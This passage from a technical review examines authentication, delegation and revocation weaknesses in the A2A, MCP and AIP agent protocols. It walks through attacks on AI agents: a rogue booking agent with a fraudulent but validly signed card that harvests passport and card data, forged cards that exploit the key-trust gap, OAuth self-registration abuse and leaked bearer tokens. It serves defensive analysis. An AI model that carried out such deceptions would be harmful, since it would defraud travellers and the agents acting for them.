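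This mandatory check works in ANP's software, as Zheng and colleagues found, but it doesn't automatically protect the customer. In the exchange that Anbiaee and colleagues describe, the requesting agent reads the other agent's description, learns what proof that agent requires, and sends an authenticated request. This protects the booking agent from false customers. Before the travel agent sends a passport number, it also needs proof of the booking agent's identity, such as that agent's signature on a fresh random number.

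The travel agent must also start with the right identifier. If it finds `did:wba:fares-lisbon.example:booking` in a search, the check correctly passes, because the fraudster controls that identifier.

A lapsed domain is harder to notice. If fares.example lapses, a stranger can buy it and publish a new document under the old identifier. A travel agent that has stored the old key would detect the change, but honest sellers also change keys, so a new key doesn't prove that the domain has a new owner.

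A booking agent with an impeccable DID can also overcharge, and nothing in the DID limits what it may do with the traveller's card.

### Eleven flaws that remain when everyone obeys

Most security tests look for people or programs that break the rules. Lotfi and colleagues looked instead for harm that A2A permits. They assume that every party follows every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional protection, including card signing. Their attacker is a logged-in participant who sends only permitted messages. They define a flaw as a combination of three things:

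V = (π, ρ, φ)

Here π is a sequence of permitted steps, ρ is a security goal from the specification that the sequence defeats, and φ is the missing rule or mechanism that would have prevented it. A sequence doesn't count if any existing rule, even a recommendation, blocks it.

To find such sequences, language models turned the specification into formal statements, collecting definitions in one pass and rules in another. Merging the results and checking them against the text produced 929 statements. Only 283 of these described a change from one state to another, such as a task going from "submitted" to "working". The software used these 283 to build a map of a whole A2A interaction, from finding an agent to finishing a task. With duplicates removed, the map had 37 states and 76 transitions. A model then searched it for weak points, such as a sensitive step with no authorization check.

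Five searches produced 17 different candidates. A second automated stage rejected one. The paper's first three authors reviewed the other 16 by hand and found one duplicate, four attacks that existing rules already prevent, and 11 real flaws. Without the duplicate, this gives

precision = 11 / (11 + 4) = 73.3%

Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision, *P*, with recall, *R*, the share of all real flaws that a method finds:

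F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = (2 × 0.733 × 1) / (0.733 + 1) = 0.846

The reported F1 score follows from the precision figure only if recall is 1, meaning that the method missed no flaws. Nobody can know whether it did, because nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws and the reviewers judged only the candidates the software gave them. The precision figure is informative, but the F1 score adds no further information.

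A test without the map gives better evidence that it is useful. When Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, the model proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the same verification. Most of them depended on steps that A2A forbids. The comparison would be stronger if both methods had been run five times.

On a benchmark of 14 other protocols, the map-building software recovered 70% of the transitions in the reference diagrams, but only 32% of the transitions it reported were in those diagrams. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to the diagrams being less detailed than the specifications. That may be right, but then the main reason to believe the 11 findings is the human review. The software's citations let reviewers check each finding in about 15 minutes or less, so other researchers could repeat the review in an afternoon.

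Two of the 11 flaws concern discovery, one the start of a task, four its execution and four its interruption. They include the loss of the user's identity when agents pass work on, and data streams that continue after somebody withdraws access. Another flaw lets a client that knows the identifier of someone else's conversation add a task to it and receive answers based on its contents. Lotfi and colleagues reported this flaw and the loss of identity to A2A's maintainers as the two most severe, and are now working on repairs with the protocol's technical steering committee. All 11 findings are about the specification, and the paper reports no attacks on running agents.

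### Skills that nobody has checked

The other discovery flaw concerns the skills on an agent card. The agent's owner writes each skill's identifier, name, description and tags, and signing the card doesn't make them true. Ghumare points out that A2A doesn't define what any skill means, so a client has to match jobs to agents with a language model or its own rules. An agent with an attractive description can therefore get work it can't do.

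Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party should vouch for skills. An airline association, for instance, could examine the ticket seller's booking agent and sign an *attestation*, a statement that the agent has the skill "book flights". The attestation would include the agent's identity, its signing key and a period of validity, and the seller would attach it to the skill on its card. Publishing one would be optional for agents, but clients would have three duties:

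- They MUST take the association's public key from a list that their owner configured in advance.
- They MUST NOT take that key from a `jku` address in the card.
- They MUST find a valid attestation before they delegate a task that their owner's policy treats as sensitive.

The ban on `jku` prevents the fraudster from exploiting the key-trust gap by inventing a "Lisbon Airline Association", signing an attestation in its name and telling clients where to download its key. Including the agent's own key prevents the fraudster from copying the seller's attestation onto another card. The duties would also apply to *extended cards*, fuller versions that some agents show only to logged-in clients.

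Lotfi and colleagues tested the idea with Alloy, a program that searches small models for counterexamples. With A2A's present protections, Alloy found a case in which a client delegated work based on a false skill claim. With the attestation rule added, it found none. The model can't show whether a suitable association exists, what it would test or who would pay for the testing. An association that signed for anyone who paid a fee would still satisfy the model. The proposal also doesn't cover an agent's behaviour after the examination, as its designers acknowledge, so an agent could pass honestly and later start copying passport numbers.

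InterSAGE, by Zou and colleagues, is more ambitious. Whoever distributes a skill would issue it as a signed credential to one agent's DID, so that no other agent could use it. The client would check the issuer, recipient and date, and confirm that the skill needs no more permissions than the agent's identity card allows. The travel agent would then know where the booking software came from and what it may do, which is useful against tampered software. This would be weaker evidence that the tickets are real, since a dishonest company can run genuine booking software. InterSAGE is so far a design, with proofs and performance tests left for later papers. The attestation rule is a smaller change and could use A2A's existing extension mechanism.

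### Why two audits disagree about A2A

In AgentThread, Zheng and colleagues passed A2A on "capability attestation". Three months later, Lotfi and colleagues reported the lack of skill attestation as a flaw. The two groups use the word for different properties. The AgentThread check, which Zheng and Zhang first defined, concerns who wrote the list of capabilities, and it requires clients to reject forged lists. Lotfi and colleagues ask whether the list is true:

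- AgentThread: author of the card = agent named in the card
- A2ABreak: skills claimed in the card ⊆ skills the agent really has

If the fraudster signs a card in their own name and lists invented skills in it, the card meets the first condition but fails the second. The two results are compatible on this point.

The key-trust gap is harder to reconcile with the pass. The copied card with the fraudster's key is a forgery, and a client that follows A2A's rules may accept it. AgentThread's verdict therefore seems too generous even by its own definition. A2A lets owners link a card to its author but doesn't require them to, and each client decides whose key to trust. Different versions of A2A don't explain the disagreement either. AgentThread tested a 0.3 software kit and A2ABreak used the text of version 1.0, but Zheng and Zhang had already noted in March that signing was optional. A company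 choosing a protocol can take the pass to mean only that A2A has a place for a signature.

### A booking agent that breaks no rule

The fraudster can do without forgery altogether. Suppose they stop copying the ticket seller's card and open a booking service called Lisbon Flight Desk at fares-lisbon.example. They publish a signed A2A card with the skill "Books flights to Lisbon on all major airlines". The service has no connection with any airline. A travel agent that needs a flight to Lisbon finds the card in a catalogue and runs all six checks:

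| Check | What the travel agent finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the record | A card at the standard address on fares-lisbon.example | Pass |
| Check the signature | Valid | Pass |
| Trust the key | The key comes from the same domain as the card | Pass |
| Match name to address | The provider's website, the booking address and the TLS certificate all belong to fares-lisbon.example | Pass |
| Check status | The key is current and the catalogue entry is active | Pass |
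| Judge the skills | The description fits the job, and there is no attestation | A2A has no rule, so the travel agent goes ahead. **A required attestation would have stopped it here.** |

The travel agent logs in and sends the traveller's name, date of birth, passport number and card details. The rogue agent accepts the task, reports that it is working, copies the data and returns a convincing ticket with an invented booking number. It then marks the task as completed. All its messages have the right format and A2A permits every change of status, so the traveller does not discover the fraud until check-in.

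If the travel agent's owner had configured an airline association's key and required the association's attestation for any task involving a passport, the travel agent would have stopped at the sixth check without sending anything. A stricter rule at the third check, such as accepting only sellers already in the key store, would also have stopped it. But that rule would exclude every honest new seller, while an attestation requirement would admit those that someone the client trusts had examined.

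Until such attesters exist, a client can at least delay sharing sensitive data. The travel agent could ask for a quote using only the route and dates, look up the flight number with the airline, and send the passport number only when it is ready to buy. This check would catch Lisbon Flight Desk if it invented its flights, but a fraudster could pass it by quoting real flights at real prices and waiting for the passport number.

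## Issuing credentials and limiting their misuse

Once the travel agent has chosen the real ticket seller, it needs a credential for the traveller's account at fares.example. Credentials leak through log files, backups and careless partners, so an issuer should assume that a thief will eventually get one. What the thief can do with it depends on how long it lasts, whose identity it carries, which service accepts it, what it permits, and whether it works for anyone who holds it.

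### Static keys and short-lived tokens

The simplest credential is a static key, a long string that a website generates once and a developer pastes into a settings file. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025), a developer's blog post, gives examples from three official MCP servers. Grafana's server takes a service account token, GitHub's takes a personal access token, and Stripe's takes a secret key typed on the command line. peteski22 blames the June 2025 revision of MCP, which had no standard way for a server to log in to the service behind it and forbade passing on the client's token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) keeps that ban but lets the MCP server obtain a separate token from the authorization server of the service behind it.

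A static key usually works until somebody deletes it, so a thief who finds one in last year's backup can probably still use it. An access token that expires after ten minutes is nearly useless in a backup. MCP only recommends short-lived access tokens, but for programs that run on a user's own device and can't store a secret securely, it requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the program uses it. If a thief and the travel agent both try to use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails and alerts the authorization server to the theft.

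### Separate fields for the user and the agent

If a travel office gave all its agents one static key, the ticket seller would see the same customer behind every booking and couldn't tell which traveller had asked for which flight. If the agents instead used each traveller's own token, the seller would see the right traveller but couldn't tell that software was acting for her.

*Token exchange*, an OAuth standard from 2020, can record both. Suppose the booking agent wants to charge the traveller's card through a payment service at pay.example. It sends the authorization server a token that represents the traveller and another that represents itself. If the server's policy allows the request, it issues a new token with fields like these:

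```
{
  "sub": "traveller-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "booking-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" } },
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user, and `act` identifies the agent now acting for her. The inner `act` records the agent that handed over the task. The last three fields specify which service should accept the token, what the token permits and when it expires.

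Suppose a thief steals the booking agent's login. If the payment service accepted that login for any customer, the thief could charge every card on file. If the service requires an exchanged token, the thief also needs a token from each traveller. However, under the standard, earlier agents in the chain are listed for information only. The payment service bases its decision on the traveller and the current agent, so listing the travel agent doesn't restrict anything by itself.

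### Which service accepts the token

The travel agent also uses a seat-map service at seats.example. A dishonest operator there could take the token that the travel agent sends and try it at fares.example. *Audience restriction* prevents this misuse by specifying in the token which service it is for, so fares.example rejects a token meant for seats.example.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client MUST name the intended MCP server in a `resource` field, both when it requests authorization and when it requests the token. The MCP server MUST then check that the token was issued for it. The client has to send the field even if the authorization server doesn't support it. If the authorization server ignores the field and issues a token with no audience, an MCP server that follows this rule has to reject a legitimate user unless it can confirm the token's purpose some other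 way. A developer who sees every login fail may well remove the check.

### What the token permits

MCP clients should ask only for the permissions, or scopes, they need. When the travel agent first contacts a server without a token, the server can reply with the scopes required for that request. If the reply doesn't list any, the client should ask for every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to include only the minimum, but whether it does depends on the server's owner.

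When the travel agent later needs another permission, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The client then calculates a new request:

scopes requested = scopes requested before ∪ scopes needed now

The Agentic AI Foundation says this helps with long tasks because the client keeps its earlier permissions. But the procedure only adds scopes and never removes them. An AI travel agent that once had to correct a passenger's name would keep requesting permission to do so, even while checking timetables. For a rare, sensitive action, it would be safer to get a separate token and discard it afterwards. Scopes are also crude, because `payments:create` covers both a $90 charge and a $9,000 one.

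### Tokens that are useless without a key

Suppose an employee at fares.example copies the travel agent's token from the seller's log. The token hasn't expired, has the right audience and permits purchases, so it passes every check so far. The employee can use it because an ordinary token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who presents it.

A *sender-constrained* token works only for a client that also holds a particular private key. With DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", this takes four steps:

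1. The travel agent generates a key pair and proves to the authorization server that it holds the private key.
2. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the access token.
3. For each request, the travel agent signs a short proof with the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The seller checks the signature, compares the proof with the request, and confirms that

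Hash(public key in the proof) = key hash in the token

The employee who copied the token can't sign a new proof. An old proof from the same log works only for the same kind of request at the same address, and only for a short time. The seller can also store the unique numbers and reject any proof that repeats one.

*Mutual TLS* provides similar protection. The travel agent presents a certificate when it connects, and the seller compares the certificate's hash with the hash in the token. Mutual TLS suits a company that already issues certificates to its software. DPoP is easier for a program on somebody's laptop, since the program can make its own key. Neither method helps if the thief controls the laptop and can sign with its key.

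MCP's core rules still use bearer tokens, and its security requirements mention neither DPoP nor mutual TLS. They require developers to store tokens safely, keep them out of web addresses and send them over encrypted connections. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they don't limit what someone can do with a leaked token.

### MCP's authorization rules since 2024

MCP's maintainers name each revision by its date, so "MCP v1.2" in a guide does not refer to a revision of the protocol, though it may refer to a version of a software development kit. The changelogs show how recent most of the protections are and suggest what an older server may still accept.

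| Revision | Main changes to authorization | What a server that stops there may accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authorization framework | Requests with no credential |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Tokens whose audience nobody checked |
| 18 June 2025 | Separate authorization servers; tokens for a named server | Clients that registered themselves under any name |
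| 25 November 2025 | Client descriptions at a web address; step-by-step scopes | Self-registered clients, as a fallback |
| 28 July 2026 | Check on which authorization server replied; credentials tied to their issuer | Self-registered clients, now deprecated; bearer tokens |

According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog, MCP's first update added OAuth. Parecki (2025), a co-author of OAuth 2.1, described the June revision's main improvement as no longer requiring MCP servers to issue tokens or log users in themselves. The revision also required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain tokens meant for another.

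In November, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) recommended Client ID Metadata Documents as a way to identify client programs. Under the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, a fraudster's program can register under a travel agent's name. With Client ID Metadata Documents, the fraudster would first need control of the travel agent's site, but another program on the traveller's computer could still intercept a reply sent to that computer.

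The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol addresses *mix-up attacks*. A client often uses several authorization servers, and a dishonest one may try to trick it into handing over a login code from an honest one. The client must now record which server it expects and compare that with the `iss` field in the reply before it sends the code anywhere. But the revision only recommends (SHOULD) that authorization servers include `iss`. If a server neither sends the field nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds without the check. A future revision is expected to make the field mandatory.

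Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration but keeps it for authorization servers that don't support the replacement. Deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months, so the maintainers shouldn't remove Dynamic Client Registration before late July 2027.

These rules apply only to servers that use authorization. Both Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (November 2025) and its July 2026 successor mark it OPTIONAL, so a new server can accept requests from unknown clients and still conform.

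### What deployed servers ask for

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of the 2026 scans, reported in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, to find 28,715 possible servers, then sent each one an MCP greeting to identify 7,973 live servers. They checked 100 of these by hand and found that one was not an MCP server. Of the 7,973, 40.55% required no credential, 29% used static keys and 30.45% used OAuth.

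The study came out in May 2026, but one flaw it reports has a 2025 identification number, so some of the data probably date from that year. Most of the open servers that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations. One exception gave anyone access to more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned the internet four times between 15 and 24 July 2026 and found 640 servers through eleven sources. Of the 414 servers tested, 91.8% had no OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a static key, so the share open to anyone could be lower, but Padilla's discussion blurs this by calling the same servers "unauthenticated". Open servers were counted separately only in the 21 July run, when 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a stranger use their tools without any credential.

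Padilla's method also favours open servers. To enter the sample, a server had to answer a greeting sent without a token, which servers that require a login normally refuse to do. This partly explains the low share of OAuth. More worryingly, 687 tools across the 640 servers appeared to let a caller run commands on the server's computer without logging in. Padilla identified these tools mainly by their names and descriptions and did not try to exploit each one.

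Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reports a much lower share of open servers from a much smaller sample. Of 179 addresses from the official MCP Registry and Smithery, 76 responded. Sixty-three of these required authentication, seven were open and six failed during the test. Smithery puts a shared login system in front of the servers it hosts, and none of the 56 that responded was open. Seven of the other 20 (35%) were open, which is close to Zhou and colleagues' result. A developer's choice of hosting platform may therefore matter more than the developer's care, although careful developers may also prefer such platforms.

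Sohail dates the data to June 2025, but the official registry did not open until that September. June 2026 would also be odd, because the registry held thousands of servers by then, and the paper describes its 29 official entries as the complete set of remote servers. Sohail also says that MCP's June 2025 revision made OAuth mandatory for hosted servers, but authorization remained optional.

| Scan | Data collected | Servers | No credential required |
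|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Probably partly 2025 | 7,973 | 40.55% |
| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | 464 | 23% |
| Sohail | June 2025, according to the paper | 76 | 9% |

These figures don't show a trend, because each scan covered different places. None weights servers by use, so an abandoned demonstration counts as much as a bank's server. They do show that not every MCP server on the internet requires a login.

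Using OAuth doesn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common group of flaws, which affected 96.6% of the servers, involved Dynamic Client Registration. A fraudster could register a program called "Travel Agent" with a return address at fares-lisbon.example and send the traveller a link. She would see the seller's genuine approval page, but her login code would go to the fraudster. PKCE, MCP's usual protection against stolen codes, requires whoever redeems a code to know a secret that the client created at the start. It doesn't help here because the fraudster started the process and created the secret.

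The 119 servers are about 5% of the 2,428 that used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues chose only servers that offered self-registration, and they had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. Their result is strong evidence against open self-registration, but it doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed.

### A2A loses the user's identity after one step

When agents pass work to each other, the last agent may be unable to tell who the user is, even if the login at each step is done carefully. Lotfi and colleagues found this loss of identity in A2A, which establishes identity through the connection between two agents and doesn't carry it in the messages. Each agent can therefore identify only the agent that called it.

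Suppose the travel agent gives the traveller's booking to Lisbon Flight Desk, the fraudster's service:

1. The traveller logs in to the travel agent and asks for a flight.
2. The travel agent passes the task to Lisbon Flight Desk, using its own credentials. The traveller's identity goes no further.
3. Lisbon Flight Desk passes part of the task to an honest agent that redeems air miles.
4. The miles agent needs access to the traveller's airline account, so it marks the task as requiring authorization.
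5. That status goes back through Lisbon Flight Desk and the travel agent to the traveller.

The request that reaches her seems to come from the travel agent. A2A gives her no way to see that it began with the miles agent and passed through Lisbon Flight Desk. She gets a credential from the airline outside A2A, and the airline can't see who will use it or on whose behalf. The credential then goes back down the chain, and Lisbon Flight Desk can keep a copy and use it later.

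Nobody can properly apply A2A's rule for protecting credentials in transit here because nobody knows which agent should receive the credential. Lotfi and colleagues propose requiring each authorization request to carry a signed token that records the original user and every agent in the chain, for example through token exchange. The returned credential should work only at the intended service and only with the intended agent's key, using DPoP or mutual TLS.

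With these changes, the airline could bind the credential to the miles agent's key, and Lisbon Flight Desk's copy would be useless. Lotfi and colleagues checked the signed record in a TLA+ model and found that A2A's existing protections still allowed the flaw, while adding the record removed it. The model doesn't cover what a traveller would do with a screen that lists three companies she has never heard of. It also doesn't cover why the airline should trust a record signed by the travel agent's authorization server if the two companies have no existing agreement.

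### AIP: a token that grows with the chain

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, tries to remove the need for a shared authorization server. The Agent Identity Protocol, published in March 2026, uses a token to which each agent adds a signed block before passing it on. A simplified chain for the Lisbon flight might look like this:

| Block | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The traveller's system | Search, book and pay; up to $300; at most three handovers; expires in 30 minutes |
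| 1 | Travel agent | The booking agent may book and pay; up to $250; reason: flight to Lisbon |
| 2 | Booking agent | The payment agent may pay; up to $250; reason: ticket purchase |
| 3 | Payment agent | Optional record of the result and its cost |

Each handover has to satisfy

permissions in block *n* ⊆ permissions in block *n* − 1

If the booking agent tried to give the payment agent a $400 limit, a verifier would reject the token. The booking agent can narrow the permissions without contacting whoever issued the token. The token travels in a header on MCP calls and in a task's metadata in A2A, so the same chain can cross both protocols. A service at the end of the chain can see the traveller's system at the start and every agent since, which was missing from the air miles example. For a single MCP call, AIP also has a compact form of the token with one signature and no chain.

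OAuth token exchange can record the original delegation chain in nested `act` fields, so Prakash overstates AIP's difference from OAuth by arguing that token exchange leaves no such record. The difference is that each agent in AIP signs its own handover, whereas in token exchange the authorization server writes the record. Prakash also dates MCP's adoption of OAuth to 2026, but it happened in 2025.

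AIP adds little delay. Checking a compact token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. On an MCP call over HTTP, the compact token added 0.22 milliseconds to a baseline of 0.30. Each handover added 340 to 380 bytes to a chained token, which stayed under 2.5 kilobytes after five handovers. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%. Prakash ran everything on one computer, without the network delays of a real deployment, but the time needed to check signatures seems unlikely to rule out the design.

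The security test is less informative. Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600. An ordinary signed token stopped four kinds but missed excessive handovers and handovers without a stated reason. Those two break rules that AIP introduced and ordinary tokens lack, so the comparison was bound to favour AIP. Repeating each attack 100 times also adds little when the verifier applies fixed rules.

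AIP's spending limit applies to each token separately, and the verifier doesn't add up what the agents have spent. The booking agent could give three payment agents tokens with a $250 limit each, and all three would pass, so some other software has to track the total. A thief can also reuse a captured token until it expires, so AIP would still benefit from something like DPoP.

Each long-lived agent publishes an identity document on its domain, signed with the agent's own key. Prakash argues that the signature exposes a forged document if an attacker takes over the domain. But the document also contains the public key, so the attacker can replace it and sign the forgery with the matching private key. A verifier would detect the forgery only if it had stored the original public key or got it from another source. An A2A card that supplies its own key has the same weakness.

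Prakash acknowledges that the first version of AIP has no working revocation system. It relies instead on tokens that last less than an hour. An agent's identity document may point to a list of revoked keys, but neither reference implementation checks it.

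## Revoking a credential so that every verifier refuses it

With AIP, a traveller who changes her mind can only wait for the tokens to expire. Other systems can revoke a token before it expires, but the revocation takes effect only after several steps. Suppose the seller's authorization server issues the travel agent a 60-minute access token at 14:00, and the traveller withdraws her permission at 14:10.

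### From the decision to the last refusal

The traveller requests revocation on her account page at fares.example. The seller's security staff could also request it if they noticed strange purchases, and the travel program could ask to have its own token revoked when she uninstalls it. The authorization server has to check who is making the request, because otherwise a stranger could revoke tokens and shut down anybody's agents.

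The order must also name the right credential. The travel agent probably also holds a refresh token, so if the server revokes only the access token, the agent can get a new one within seconds. The traveller wants to withdraw the whole *grant*, meaning every token that came from her approval. If a thief had copied one access token from a log, the seller could revoke just that token and leave the overnight price watch running.

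The revocation then has to reach every verifier. The booking agent may run on eight servers, each of which accepts the token. If they check it offline, by its signature and expiry time, the authorization server has no record of which servers have received it. A server that instead queried the authorization server about the token at 14:09 may reuse the answer for a minute. A *gateway*, which checks requests before they reach a tool, may have stored its own decision to let the travel agent book.

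Some work is already running at 14:10. The payment provider may have accepted a charge, and the price watch may have an open stream of updates. Revocation takes effect at the next check, so a job that faces no further checks continues. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, warns that long tasks may outlive the access tokens they started with. The agent then has to renew its token, and the authorization server can refuse each renewal.

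### How many calls get through

The damage depends on the length of the exposure window and the speed of the agent:

calls after revocation = calls per second × exposure window in seconds

The traveller's token expires at 15:00, 50 minutes after she withdraws her permission. If the seller checks it offline and the travel agent makes two calls a second, 50 × 60 × 2 = 6,000 calls can still succeed.

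| How the seller checks the token | Longest exposure | Calls at 2 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, 60-minute token revoked at minute 10 | 50 minutes | 6,000 |
| Offline, 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 600 |
| With the issuer, reusing each answer for 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 120 |
| With the issuer on every call | Until the next call | None, apart from calls in progress |

The 5-minute token allows at most 600 calls after revocation, and an average of 300 if revocations come at random moments. Both figures assume that the authorization server refuses to renew the token. If the refresh token still works, a short lifetime gives no protection.

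Shorter token lifetimes require more renewals. For 10,000 agents, 5-minute tokens need about 33 renewals a second, while 60-minute tokens need about 3. An authorization server can probably handle 33 a second, so outages are a bigger concern. If the server is down for ten minutes, every 5-minute token expires and all 10,000 agents stop. With 60-minute tokens and evenly spread renewals, about a sixth of the agents would stop.

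Checking every call with the issuer requires many more requests, with the same agents causing 20,000 checks a second. Reusing each answer for 60 seconds would reduce that to about 167 a second if each agent used only one server.

### Six ways to spread the news

With expiry alone, no one notifies the verifiers. The authorization server refuses the next renewal, and the current token stays valid until it expires. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft by staff of OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, describes short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation but doesn't define "short". Relying on expiry is reasonable for a five-minute token that only reads timetables, but it is weak protection for one that can buy tickets, since a program can make many purchases in five minutes.

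Since 2013, OAuth has had a *revocation endpoint*, a web address at the authorization server where a client hands in a token it no longer needs. The server confirms that the token belongs to that client and invalidates it. A rogue program won't hand in its own token, so the traveller still needs her account page. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that the standard itself recognises that the change may reach some servers later than others. The endpoint notifies only the issuer, so the verifiers have to be notified another way.

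In *token introspection*, the verifier sends the token to the authorization server and asks whether it is still active. The token can then be a meaningless string, so Kasselman and colleagues prefer this method when a token should reveal as little as possible. But the method also reduces privacy, because the authorization server can see when and where the travel agent uses the token. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) consider the extra network delay acceptable in most cases. They argue that revoking a token is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, if verifiers only check it offline.

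A *status list* is a signed file with one bit for each credential, set to 1 if the issuer has revoked it. The verifier periodically downloads the whole list and looks up the bit itself, so the issuer can't tell which credential is being checked. A list for a million credentials takes 125,000 bytes before compression. Subramanian and Sengupta also suggest a *cryptographic accumulator*, a short value that summarises all the valid credentials. Each credential carries a proof that the summary includes it, and the proof fails once the issuer removes the credential. This saves space, but a verifier with yesterday's summary will still accept a credential that the issuer revoked this morning.

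*Shared Signals*, a framework from the OpenID Foundation, lets an issuer send signed notices such as "session revoked" to services that subscribe. The issuer can push each notice or let the subscriber collect it. Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a service that receives a notice MUST stop using the affected cached tokens and enforce the change "without undue delay". However, subscribing is only a MAY, so a service that never subscribes gets no notices and doesn't violate this requirement.

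Account-wide revocation cancels all of a user's tokens at once. Parecki's draft *Global Token Revocation* defines a request for this. According to Liu and colleagues, the draft distinguishes accepting the request from completing it and allows an optional message on completion. But "complete" means that the issuer has revoked its own tokens and requires the user to log in again, and doesn't require confirmation from the gateways. Account-wide revocation is right for a stolen laptop but excessive for one unwanted travel program, because the traveller would have to approve all her other agents again.

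| Mechanism | Delay until the last refusal | Load | If the issuer is unreachable | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | Up to the token's lifetime | 33 renewals a second for 10,000 agents with 5-minute tokens | Tokens work until they expire, then agents stop | Issuer sees renewals but not uses |
| Revocation endpoint | Until expiry, at verifiers that check offline | One request per revocation | The order can't get through | Very low |
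| Asking the issuer on each use | Until the next call, plus any caching | 20,000 checks a second for the same agents | Verifier must refuse or take a risk | Issuer sees every use |
| Status list | Up to the time between downloads | One download per verifier each time | Verifier has only its old copy | Issuer sees downloads but not which token |
| Pushed events | Usually seconds; until expiry if a notice goes missing | One notice per subscriber | Silence looks like good news | Subscribers learn about changes to the user's account |
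| Account-wide revocation | Depends on how the issuer informs verifiers | One request, then a new login for every agent | The order can't get through | Services need a shared identifier for the user |

Liu and colleagues compared ten revocation mechanisms in a simulation with 1,000 gateways, in which an operator suppressed news of a revocation on its way to 20% of them. Only two approaches met all their conditions. One regularly polled a signed log, and the other pushed each notice and let gateways recover missed ones from each other or from a log. Polling let through 50.5 calls per gateway after revocation and used 6 messages per gateway. Pushing with recovery let through 0.88 calls but used 8 messages. When the operator cut off half the gateways, recovery took 9.5 messages, above the preset limit of 8.1.

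Some of these results depended on the test conditions. Expiry failed because it leaves no record of a revocation, although the tokens did stop working after 60 seconds. The status list used 750,000 bytes per gateway, about as much as six uncompressed lists for a million tokens, and real lists are often compressed. The researchers also tested simplified models they had written themselves, not products.

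Combining 5-minute tokens with pushed revocation notices seems the best choice for most sellers. The notice normally arrives within seconds. If it is lost, the verifier still refuses the token within five minutes because it checks the expiry time against its own clock.

How much a delay in revocation matters also depends on what the token permits. In Subramanian and Sengupta's holiday example, a coordinating agent revokes every "hold" token when the user approves the plan, then issues new tokens for paying. A hold token that works for another minute might tie up an aircraft seat, while a payment token could cost the user money. Because revocation is routine in that design, an issuer that plans its capacity around rare emergencies would underestimate the load.

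### When the status is unknown

Suppose the seller's booking agent tries to check a token and the authorization server doesn't answer. If the booking agent *fails closed*, it refuses the request, and honest customers can't book until the server is back. If it *fails open*, it accepts the request, which may come from somebody whose permission has ended. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, failing closed reduced availability for legitimate calls by a fifth when a fifth of the gateways lost contact.

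The choice can look like a simple comparison of costs. If *p* is the chance that the issuer has revoked the token, the seller should accept the request when

*p* × loss from accepting a revoked token < (1 − *p*) × cost of refusing a valid one

Suppose the issuer has revoked one token in 10,000, a fraudulent ticket costs $900, and turning away an honest customer costs $5. Accepting a request then costs 9 cents on average and refusing it costs about $5, so failing open seems much better.

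The value of *p* is the weak point, because a thief who can block the connection to the authorization server will do so just before using a revoked token. Revoked tokens may then be far more common among requests of unknown status than among all requests. With these costs, refusing requests of unknown status becomes cheaper than accepting them once more than about one in 180 carries a revoked token.

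A seller can set different rules for different requests. When its booking agent can't check a token, the agent could still answer questions about timetables but refuse purchases and changes to passenger details. Liu and colleagues also don't recommend one rule for all cases. For high-impact work, they suggest pausing new calls until the gateways confirm the revocation, checking each call with the issuer, or ending the affected part of the task.

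### What MCP and A2A leave open

MCP has never required that ending a session withdraw access, as the formal session-close check found. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states only that agents SHOULD implement credential revocation mechanisms, without naming a mechanism or setting a time limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither protocol specifies every step from a revocation order to its enforcement. They read MCP's June 2025 revision, but the July 2026 changes didn't add the missing steps.

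A2A also leaves revocation open when an agent pauses a task to ask for more authority, for example to book a more expensive fare. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes a working draft of A2A that deliberately does not define how long the resulting credential lasts or how anyone revokes it, leaving both to the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension. Under the draft, a credential from one such pause must not be assumed to cover later messages in the same task. This limits reuse but doesn't let the traveller take back an approval.

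AGNTCY's own software avoids part of the problem by checking every tool call against an administrator's policy. If the administrator removes the travel agent's right to book, the change can apply to its next call without waiting for a new token. This is like checking with the issuer on every use, except that the check goes to a policy service. It works when the request includes the tool's name, as in MCP. A2A requests have no field for the skill they invoke, so the policy service has no name to look up.

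### A2A streams that outlast permission

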